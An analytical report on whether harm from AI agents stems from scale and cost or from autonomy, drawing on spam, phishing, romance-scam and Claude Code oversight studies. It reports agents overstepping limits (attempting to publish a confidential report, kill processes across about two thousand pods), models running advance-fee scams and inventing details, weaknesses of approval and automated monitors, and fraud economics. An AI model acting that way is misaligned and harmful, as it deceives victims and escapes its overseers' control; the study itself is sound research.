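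Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Where AI Provides Value*, illustrate all four. An AI system can sharpen video far faster than a person could (speed), or choose advertisements for every user of every website (scale). A chatbot can write poetry, essays and computer code, though a specialist may do any one of them better (scope). A chess program or a model of protein folding can weigh more factors than any person can (sophistication). Scope and sophistication are forms of capability, as this report uses the term. Schneier and Sanders do not list low cost separately, although several of Schneier's examples depend on it.

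Neither essay gives a test for when a change in degree becomes a change in kind, so the claim that this has happened is hard to dispute. It seems reasonable to call a change one of kind if it makes possible something that no number of people could have done the old way, or if something that used to protect people stops working entirely.

High-speed trading passes the first test, since no number of human traders could carry out a strategy that depends on reacting within a thousandth of a second. Schneier's example of lawsuits passes the second. Because suing is expensive, the other side can infer from a lawsuit that the person suing is serious. If suing became free, they could no longer infer this. He also predicts that courts would receive far more cases, but this alone would be a change in degree, which a government could handle by hiring more judges.

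Propaganda is a less clear case. Schneier and Sanders write that chatbots have already changed its nature by allowing artificial voices to overwhelm human speech. Governments could always pay people to post, so propaganda fails the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on the audience. Readers lose something useful if they can no longer judge how popular an opinion is from the number of people expressing it, but if they never trusted those numbers much, the main effect is more posts to scroll past.

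Tailored fraud fails the first test, since criminals have always been able to research a rich victim. I think it passes the second because of Herley's profit condition. While an attack costs more than it brings in, hardly anyone attempts it, and a 20% fall in cost may make no difference. Once the cost drops below the expected gain, it becomes worthwhile to attack every similar target. A gradual fall in cost can therefore cause a sudden rise in attacks on people who were previously safe because they were not worth attacking.

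Across a population, though, the change could look gradual. People differ in how much a criminal could take from them, so as attacks became cheaper, criminals would target the wealthy first, then the comfortable, and eventually nearly everyone. The total number of attacks would rise smoothly even though each person lost their protection quite abruptly, so the lack of a sudden jump in the statistics is weak evidence against a change in kind.

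### How many agents can run

Schneier and Sanders note that an operator with a given amount of computing power usually has to trade scale for sophistication. Epoch AI's estimates give a rough measure of this trade-off. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the projected supply of the memory chips that limit production of AI hardware from 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many processors manufacturers could build with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each processor could run at once. They count one continuously running model session as one agent.

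On this basis, the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

These figures are projections of what the hardware could support, and nobody has counted that many agents at work. The estimates are sensitive to their assumptions, and delays in building data centres could mean the figures are reached later. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an earlier and openly speculative calculation, gives a central estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers for a company like OpenAI, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

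In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for models' output appears to be rising much faster than the supply of computing to produce it. A shortage could keep prices up and keep some marginal attacks unprofitable for longer.

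A shortage would not prevent large-scale crime, because a criminal needs only a tiny share of the total. Li and Bye's lowest figure implies roughly 33 million agents running at once, and a fraudster with 10,000 copies would use 0.03% of that. The fraudster is more likely to be limited by the price of each attempt, the difficulty of opening enough accounts, or a provider that notices what the copies are doing.

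## How to hold autonomy fixed

The simplest case for the scale claim starts from programs far less sophisticated than AI agents. In numbered steps, it is:

1. Programs that decide almost nothing, such as spam senders, worms and trading programs with fixed rules, have done serious harm.
2. Cheap, parallel or fast action can therefore do serious harm without autonomy.
3. AI agents make action cheaper, more parallel and faster for many more kinds of task.
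4. The new harm from AI agents therefore comes mainly from cost, numbers and speed, and less from what each agent decides for itself.

Steps 1 and 2 hold if autonomy refers to choosing means or ends, but not if it refers to running unsupervised, since a worm can spread for months with nobody watching. Step 3 has good support, including the falling cost of the tailored attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe.

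The last step is weak because harms from older automated systems show only that scale can be enough to cause harm, not that it explains the harm that agents add. Similarly, knowing that lightning can start a forest fire without help from people doesn't tell us whether lightning or a campfire started last summer's fire.

Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, describes a crime in this gap. He expects future malware to read every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter about whatever it finds, perhaps an affair, a lie on a CV or cheating in an exam. The crime needs scale, because few people have any given one of these secrets and the attacker doesn't know who has which. But it also needs a decision about each victim that no programmer could have written in advance. We can't use the history of spam to judge how much those decisions matter, because spam never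 involved any.

So the argument also needs the premise that harm depends heavily on scale when agents decide the same amount, and only a little on how much they decide when scale is the same. Whether this is true is an empirical question.

### A grid of four cases

Holding autonomy fixed means comparing cases with equal decision independence and different scale, cost or speed. The smallest useful comparison has four cases.

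| | Small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Low decision independence** | A script sends one customer the wrong return label | A spam program sends one fixed message to ten million people |
| **High decision independence** | One agent publishes a confidential report on a public website | Ten thousand agents each research one person and write that person a blackmail letter |

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the near miss with the confidential report, which happened at Anthropic itself. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's programming agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Without that check, one copy of the agent would have done the harm with a single action.

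Another of Anthropic's near misses is harder to classify. A single agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are units of software running on a cluster of computers. The scale was small when measured by the number of copies, but the damage would have been large because of what the agent had access to. A fair comparison also has to keep access and capability equal in all four cells.

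Each row of the grid holds autonomy fixed while scale varies, and each column holds scale fixed while autonomy varies. More actions nearly always do more total harm, so the results support the scale claim only if harm rises much more along a row than down a column. The table below uses invented units of harm to show which results would support each side.

| What the result supports | Low independence, small scale | Low independence, large scale | High independence, small scale | High independence, large scale |
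|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scale claim | 1 | 90 | 2 | 100 |
| The autonomy explanation | 1 | 2 | 90 | 100 |
| Neither on its own | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

In the top row, moving to large scale adds 89 or 98 units of harm, while letting the system make more decisions adds only 1 or 10. The row for the autonomy explanation has the same numbers with scale and autonomy swapped. In the bottom row, either change alone adds 4 units and both together add 99, so most of the harm appears only when agents are both numerous and independent.

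Autonomy and scale have no common unit, so a researcher could make either one look more important by comparing a large change in it with a small change in the other. For example, going from one copy of an agent to ten million is a huge change, while letting an agent choose its own search terms is a tiny one. The fairest comparison is probably between changes that somebody could make in practice, such as a limit on copies that a provider could enforce and a restriction on methods that a developer could build in.

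The grid leads to two thought experiments for any particular harm. In the first, a single copy of the agent runs at human speed. If the harm would still occur, that supports the autonomy explanation. In the second, thousands of copies still run, but a person makes every decision in advance. If the harm would still occur, that supports the scale explanation. If the harm would not occur in either case, it requires both autonomy and scale.

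### When the causes do not divide

If a harm needs both causes, the question of what share belongs to each may have no answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in a 1974 article that a journal later reprinted, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). He was objecting to claims about how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. He argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign each a quantity of the result. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

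The area of a rectangle is a simple illustration. A rectangle 2 metres long and 3 metres wide has an area of 6 square metres, and no part of the 6 belongs to the length rather than the width. A change in area can't be divided between them either, because each dimension's share depends on which one changes first. Suppose the rectangle grows to 4 metres by 9, which adds 30 square metres. If we lengthen it first, the extra length adds 6 and the extra width adds 24. If we widen it first, the extra width adds 12 and the extra length adds 18.

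Total harm from agents might be roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the average harm of each attempt, with better decisions by the agent raising that average. Scale and decisions would then multiply to produce the harm, as length and width multiply to produce a rectangle's area, so a statement such as "70% of the harm came from scale" would mean nothing. We could still predict how much harm would remain if somebody halved the number of attempts.

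Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four-cell grid is a small table of this kind. Lewontin also pointed out that the effect of holding one factor fixed depends on the value we fix it at. If two varieties of a plant grow to almost the same height in mild weather but to very different heights in heat, growing every plant in the heat can make their heights vary more, even though it removes the differences in temperature.

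The effect of scale can depend on the level of autonomy. A hundred times as many copies of a fixed-message program send the same message to a hundred times as many people, but a hundred times as many research agents write a hundred times as many different letters. Greater scale could therefore look harmless in a test of the program and dangerous in a test of the agents, so a researcher has to repeat the test at several levels of autonomy, holding autonomy fixed each time.

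Lewontin's argument still allows some comparisons of causes. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to credit one factor over the other in a single case, but notes that one factor may still account for more of the variation across a population. For example, we could ask whether harm across many deployments varies more with their scale than with their autonomy. The answer would hold only for the deployments in the sample. If almost every agent on the market had the same degree of autonomy, autonomy could explain little of the variation in harm, and scale would look more important than it is.

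Adding copies may also change what the system decides. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes a simulated consultancy in which agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. These organisations got more done than single agents but were less faithful to what people wanted. A test that varies the number of copies should therefore start with copies that can't communicate, because communication may change their decisions too.

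Real deployments rarely change one factor at a time. *How are AI agents used?* points out that when agents replace people, their actions tend to be faster and more alike, and by definition leave people out. Speed therefore increases at the same time as supervision decreases. The same study calls the resulting risks mostly theoretical so far.

### The cost of supervision

Simple arithmetic connects scale to one of the three senses of autonomy, running unsupervised. Let c be the computing cost of an attempt, w the hourly wage of the person who supervises it, and h the hours that this person spends on it. Then

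> cost per attempt = c + wh

and in a working time T, one operator can manage at most

> T/h attempts.

Suppose computing costs $4 per attempt and the supervisor earns $50 an hour.

| | One hour of supervision per attempt | One minute of supervision per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $54 | $4.83 |
| Human time for 1,000 attempts | 1,000 hours | About 17 hours |
| Most attempts in a 40-hour week | 40 | 2,400 |
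| Saving if computing became free | 7% | 83% |

Less supervision makes each attempt cheaper and lets one person run more of them. The fall in AI prices also has a large effect only on work that already needs little human time. If each attempt takes an hour of supervision, even free computing would barely change the operator's costs.

The cost of supervision can also determine whether a crime happens at all, since under Herley's condition an attack must bring in more on average than it costs. If the average attempt in this example brings in $10, the crime is profitable only when supervision takes less than about seven minutes.

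Speed has a similar limit. Suppose people must do the part of a job that took a share s of the original time, and agents do the rest k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k of the original time. This is always more than s, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however fast the agents are. If people must do a tenth of the work, agents that are a hundred times faster speed up the whole job about ninefold, and even faster agents could not speed it up more than tenfold. In the worked example, if a person alone would need an hour per attempt, a minute of supervision makes s equal to 1/60. The speed-up is then at most 60, which would cut 1,000 hours to about 17.

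There is some evidence of this limit in software development. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which large gains on individual coding tasks led to much smaller gains in finished output, because later human steps remained bottlenecks.

T/h is a maximum because it assumes that the operator and the agents never have to wait for each other. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this waiting with several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In one example, a procurement manager's agents each handle a purchase and may lack some detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. If every purchase needs one answer and the manager is available half the time, the agents can complete on average no more than one purchase every two periods, and adding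 agents only makes the queue longer.

An agent in this model can also search old records for the missing detail, and if it succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer. Wang and colleagues developed a policy for deciding which agents should search, which should ask and whom the manager should answer first. In simulations, it cut the total penalty for delay, searching and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. So h depends partly on how well an agent can solve its own problems, and more choice of means can reduce the need for supervision.

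Suppose a researcher fixes supervision at one hour per attempt and compares one attempt with ten thousand. Ten thousand attempts would require 10,000 hours of human attention, or about five years of full-time work. An operator with enough money could hire the staff, but most would run fewer agents or only pretend to supervise. Fixing supervision this way would therefore limit scale, which the researcher needs to vary.

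A fair test therefore keeps the agent's freedom to choose its means and ends fixed, and lets supervision per attempt fall as the number of attempts rises. The researcher would give the same agent the same tools and a goal set by a person, and change only the number of copies and the human time spent on each.

### How closely people supervise agents

Most people who use agents stay far below these limits. Johnston and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, in a week of June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at once. Inside the company, where employees have no usage limits, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point that week.

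The median OpenAI employee had agents running for two and a half hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours, with hours on parallel tasks added together. An employee who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work. Few people are likely to keep even that up for long. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally fried from supervising several fast streams of work.

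People also check individual actions less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the share of sessions without any manual approval rose from roughly 20% among new users to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

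People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, so harder work got less supervision per action. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as the formula T/h would predict. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

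Much of the supervision that remains happens before or after the agent runs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits on their agents, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. They were more careful when more was at stake. One approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews may reflect one company's habits.

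Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they approve agents' actions. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or using an outside service, without looking at it closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents had done. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their own carelessness.

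In the survey, developers gave agents very different amounts of independence for the same kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%. Researchers running the grid test could therefore compare the harm done by agents that do similar work with different degrees of freedom, though careless developers may also be the ones who give their agents the most freedom.

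Even when people approve an agent's actions, they may not have judged them carefully. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on the screen with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real developers would. Users do push back when the question seems worth considering, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes.

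### Labour and judgement

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. By that definition, a test that lets supervision fall as scale rises also lets autonomy rise. If the larger deployment does more harm, a defender of the autonomy explanation can reasonably say that autonomy caused it.

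The reply is partly right. If agents must run unsupervised to be used at large scale, then the lack of supervision is one cause of any harm that large-scale use does. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* shows the connection in practice, since a user can't start a large task and walk away when the agent must ask before every command. Supporters of the scale claim have to accept this. They can claim only that scale matters more than how much each agent decides for itself, not that it matters more than how long each agent runs alone.

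But as with the approval rule for refund claims, supervision adds labour as well as judgement. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about ceding control concerns the loss of judgement. If supervision prevents harm only because the extra labour is expensive, that supports the scale explanation.

Researchers could separate the effects of cost and judgement by adding one without the other. In the worked example, increasing supervision from a minute to an hour adds $49.17 to the cost of each attempt. A fee of $49.17 per attempt would add the same cost without adding judgement. If the fee reduced harm as much as the extra supervision did, the supervision had worked by making attempts more expensive. An automatic check would add judgement at almost no cost. If it reduced harm while the number of attempts stayed the same, the harm had come from a lack of judgement.

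Anthropic's new default for Claude Code, auto mode, comes close to the second experiment. A separate program reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, and the user no longer approves each one. The program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

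In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and doubts that it could catch a malicious software package that looks like an ordinary part of a project.

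If the results hold up, they count against the idea that human involvement is valuable in itself. Agents did less harm with less human approval, because the automatic check worked better than review by a tired person. The results would also support a more careful version of the autonomy explanation, in which the danger comes from decisions that no person or automatic system checks effectively.

The same data can be used to estimate how much labour approvals take. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). If the whole difference came from removing approvals, approvals had been taking up about a fifth of the time per pull request. The true share could be lower, because more productive developers may simply have adopted auto mode sooner.

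In crime, supervision only adds labour, because a fraudster will approve every letter and switch off an automatic check if the provider allows it. A test on crime can therefore let supervision vary, and autonomy could explain little of the resulting difference in harm. In a test on accidents, autonomy could explain much more of the difference, since an attentive user might have stopped the harmful action. That test should also keep the quality of checking equal, for example by running the same automatic check on one copy and on ten thousand.

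## Spam and fraud

For decades, spam programs did a great deal of harm with almost no autonomy. A person wrote the message, picked the product and supplied the addresses, and the program filled in the blanks and sent the messages. Spam is therefore a good first case for the test that holds autonomy fixed. It is also one of the few crimes whose success rate researchers have measured from inside the operation.

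### One sale in twelve million messages

In the spring of 2008, researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. *Spamalytics*, their account of the experiment, traces the messages from the criminals' servers to the sale. Storm passed its orders through intermediary computers, and the researchers ran eight of these. When orders passed through them, the researchers replaced links in the messages with links to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. They added no spam of their own, and the recipients would otherwise have received the same messages with more dangerous links.

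The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and the researchers observed it for 26 days.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy something | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the copied site showed an error at checkout and some of the 28 payments might have failed. Two other campaigns tried to trick people into installing Storm itself, disguised as software for viewing a postcard. They succeeded more often, about once in 265,000 messages and once in 178,000.

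At $100 per buyer, the pharmacy campaign's 28 sales would have brought in $2,800, so it could make a profit only if each message cost less than a thousandth of a cent. A person sending one message a minute would make a sale about once per century of full-time work. Spam would therefore disappear if it had to be sent by a single copy of the program running at human speed. Requiring people to make every decision in advance would not stop it, because people had already chosen the methods and goals of the infected computers, which then ran unsupervised.

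Most of the harm from spam fell on people who never bought anything. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. When an action is cheap enough, somebody will do it for a tiny gain, even if it causes much larger losses for others.

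### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

A spammer can sell pills without talking to anybody, but the "Nigerian prince" fraud, in which the victim pays a fee to release a promised fortune, requires a long correspondence with each person who replies. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* uses this difference to explain why so many of the emails mention Nigeria when the senders could easily name another country. On one website that collects the emails, 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention some other West African country. The scam is so notorious that by 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria".

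Herley argues that scammers write ridiculous emails to put most readers off. Everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time, and those who become suspicious before paying waste it. Scammers cannot tell which readers are gullible, but sceptical ones are unlikely to reply to a ridiculous email.

When conversations with victims cost less, a different email becomes the most profitable one for the scammer to send. This table uses invented figures and assumes that each victim who pays earns the scammer $2,000 after costs.

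| | Far-fetched email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 500 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 50 |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | $30,400 | −$99,000 |
| Profit at two cents a conversation | $39,990 | $99,801 |

A believable email is the worse choice for scammers who write their own replies, because it attracts too many people who back out. If a model writes the replies, the believable email becomes the better choice, and thirty more people lose their money. If Herley is right, scammers who automate their conversations will probably stop mentioning Nigeria, and people who used to recognise the emails easily will need to be more careful.

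Herley also notes that fake victims can ruin a scammer's business. In his model, a tenfold fall in the density of real victims can reduce the number the scammer finds a thousandfold. Some people already waste scammers' time as a hobby, and defenders now use language models to do it in bulk. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes a likely arms race in which scammers build agents to tell fake victims from real ones. Wasting a scammer's time does much less harm to the scammer when a model does the work for two cents, so the information fake victims collect may be their more lasting benefit.

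### Phishing by people and by models

Cheap conversation is useful to criminals only if models are reasonably good at fraud. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between models and people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 participants, mostly around universities, told them to expect marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. An email succeeded if the recipient clicked a link.

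| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email, for about four cents. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took 34 minutes per person.

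The recipients and the goal were the same for every group, but the amount of tailoring differed. The human experts wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a different one for each person. The two scores of 54% therefore don't show that the model was as good as a person at tailoring.

The last two groups are a better test because they used the same tool and differed mainly in supervision. In one, a person checked each email, which took at least a minute, and edited nearly half of them, mostly by changing a few words. The click rate was two percentage points higher with checking, which in a group of about 25 is less than one person. Removing the human made the attack cheaper without noticeably changing how dangerous each email was.

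In a much larger experiment, people personalised phishing emails more effectively than models did. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or a model had written them. The click rate rose to 10.0% when models personalised the emails and 24.2% when people did. The AI system cost about three cents an email. It started with only an email address and used only models that ran on the researchers' own computers, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

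Neither the generic nor the AI-personalised emails involved much autonomy. To personalise an email, a program looked up the recipient's address, kept the first five search results, had one model write a profile and had another write the email. The models chose the wording and the pretext but not the steps. For the same number of emails, this small amount of judgement about each recipient multiplied clicks by about two and a half, and human judgement multiplied them by about six.

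The table below shows when each method is profitable. It combines the click rates that Czybik and colleagues measured with the 34 minutes of manual work, valued at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use. It also includes their estimate that sending an email costs one cent.

| Email | Click rate | Cost per email | Most profitable when a click is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
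| Generic | 3.9% | $0.01 | 26 to 49 cents |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0% | $0.04 | 49 cents to about $22 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | $3.11 | More than about $22 |

Before models could write tailored emails, a generic email was the better choice for any target whose click was worth less than about $15. Models have therefore brought tailored attacks to a large group of people who used to get only generic ones. Heiding and colleagues assume that a click is worth about $3.20 on average, which is well inside the range where tailoring with a model is the better choice. That figure is uncertain because they took the share of clicks that lead to money from ordinary online marketing and left out the time it takes to turn a click into cash.

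The models' advantage over human attackers in the experiment was that their judgement of what would appeal to each person cost three cents. A defender of the autonomy explanation can fairly say that the emails work better because a machine now makes this judgement, but people still make it better than those models did, and rich targets have always faced human attackers.

### Romance, marketplace and telephone scams

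The most damaging frauds depend on weeks of conversation rather than a single email. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts the victim online and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, largely by following scripts. They then handed the victims to senior specialists, who got them to invest.

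The researchers also tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers did so for the agent and 18% for the person. They also reported trusting the agent more.

The human partners and the agent had roughly equal autonomy in this experiment. Both followed a seven-day agenda based on real scam manuals and chose their own words, and neither chose the goal. But the human partners recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. With so few volunteers, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

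The agent probably succeeded partly because it was so attentive. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A worker in a scam compound may handle dozens of conversations at once and can't give any of them much attention. If attentiveness wins trust, the low cost of agents makes each conversation more persuasive as well as allowing more of them.

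*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would run the whole conversation in a smaller and quicker fraud. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten models to offer free patio furniture online and get the buyer to pay a delivery fee in advance. The instructions did not contain a jailbreak or the word "scam". In 737 of 1,200 conversations, the buyer paid at least part of the $70 fee. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment, and for four of the models the seller's side alone cost less than half a cent.

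The study had no human sellers, so it can't show whether models are better or worse at this scam than people. The same model played both seller and buyer, and the buyers' instructions made three of the four types of buyer fairly easy to persuade. The fourth type wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Squire warns against applying any of these rates to real people, and the experiment is better evidence of how willing models are to run the scam and how much it costs.

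Every seller had the same goal and the same freedom to choose its words, but the models behaved very differently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 invented a phone number for 16 of the suspicious buyers, and all 16 paid. Grok 4.7 refused the task in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the scam and agreed to payment on delivery. Across all ten models, 384 conversations ended with the seller refusing, warning the buyer or accepting payment on delivery, though sometimes only because the buyer insisted.

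An ordinary script would never have refused, so the models' independence protected some of the buyers here, the opposite of what the autonomy explanation would predict. This is also partial evidence against Carlini's claim that models, unlike human staff, will do whatever they are told. But the protection is weak, because a criminal can try all ten models and keep the most obedient one.

Telephone fraud depends on the voice as well as the words. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and tried to tell AI voices from human ones. On average they did worse than chance. They relied on hesitation, tone and emotion, all of which speech software can now imitate. The experiment shows that people can no longer rely on their ears to detect an AI voice, but it did not test whether anyone would have paid. It also provides little evidence about autonomy,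 because it used recordings rather than agents that make decisions.

### Were messages ever the limit?

Some of the best evidence on online crime suggests that writing and sending messages was never the hard part. If criminals mainly lack ways to collect money, or victims who will listen, cheap agents will send many more messages without causing much more fraud.

Payment has been a bottleneck for some crimes. Herley argues that thieves who steal bank passwords run short of money mules before they run short of passwords. Spam merchants had a similar problem. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the advertisement to the delivery of the goods, buying some of the products themselves. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the medicines, software and imitation luxury goods that the spam advertised. Spammers could replace a blocked website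 within hours, but finding another bank was much harder.

Recipients' attention was also scarce, as Storm's one sale per twelve million messages shows. Sending more messages may make it scarcer, since people who receive ten scams a day probably learn to ignore them.

The staffing of scam compounds is strong evidence that the labor of holding conversations seriously limits online fraud. Squire cites United Nations investigators who estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. Gangs would not feed, house and guard so many people if they didn't need them to talk to victims.

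Scammers can also collect money more easily when victims send it themselves. A thief who uses a stolen password has to move the money before the bank reverses the transfer, but banks are less likely to reimburse a victim who trusted the scammer and paid willingly. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a Senate investigation of the three largest banks behind Zelle, an American payment service. In 2023, the banks reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time, compared with 38% for payments that the customer had not authorised. Cryptocurrency makes collection even easier. Gressel and colleagues estimate that more than $75 billion was laundered through scam-linked accounts in four years.

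So the objection is largely right about stolen passwords and spam for goods, but much weaker for frauds based on conversation. Even in those frauds, the work that still needs people limits the number of scams. If models took over all the work of 87% of the Myanmar division's staff, and the other jobs still needed as many people per scam, the same number of staff could run at most about eight times as many scams. The limit could be higher, because some of the other 13% manage the workers the models would replace.

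In the most recent accounts, criminals were still some way from that limit. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues, in interviews up to 2025, that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. At a conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed software from scam compounds that drafts replies, clones voices and tracks each victim like a sales lead. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he stressed that the tools help a person run the scam but do not automate it. Prices have fallen quickly since the interviews, so cost may no longer be why gangs still use people. Gangs also trust only their best people with the final request for money, because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work.

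Some of the other bottlenecks may be easing too. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Human Security that AI makes it much easier to set up a phone farm, a collection of phones that criminals use to run large numbers of accounts. Human Security sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it stands to gain from the warning.

### Counting AI-enabled fraud

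Total losses are an uncertain measure of how much AI has added to fraud, because they depend heavily on what counts as an AI-powered scam. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse*, put American losses in the billions of dollars and report that older people suffer most.

All 34 romance-baiting insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Almost all recent romance-baiting losses are therefore AI-enabled if any use of AI counts, but the figure from these interviews drops to zero if a model has to run the whole scam, because no insider described such a case. Neither figure measures how much money victims would have lost without AI.

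Official counts usually rely on complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center can record only what people notice and report, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the messages or produced the voice. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Heiding and colleagues cite the centre's figures for phishing, which grew from about 115,000 complaints in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but criminals could not have used ChatGPT for most of that period because it was not released until November 2022.

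The number of victims each scammer handles would be a more useful statistic for testing the scale explanation. If agents mainly replace labour, that number should rise sharply while the methods stay familiar.

### When the agent is the victim

People now also let agents shop and pay for them, so scams can deceive agents too. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported scam websites, including fake shops and investment platforms, and gave agents tasks to complete on them. Each site showed signs of fraud before the agent had to commit itself. The sites deceived agents in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on which of six models the agent used. The agents were more likely to pay than to hand over passwords or cryptocurrency wallet details.

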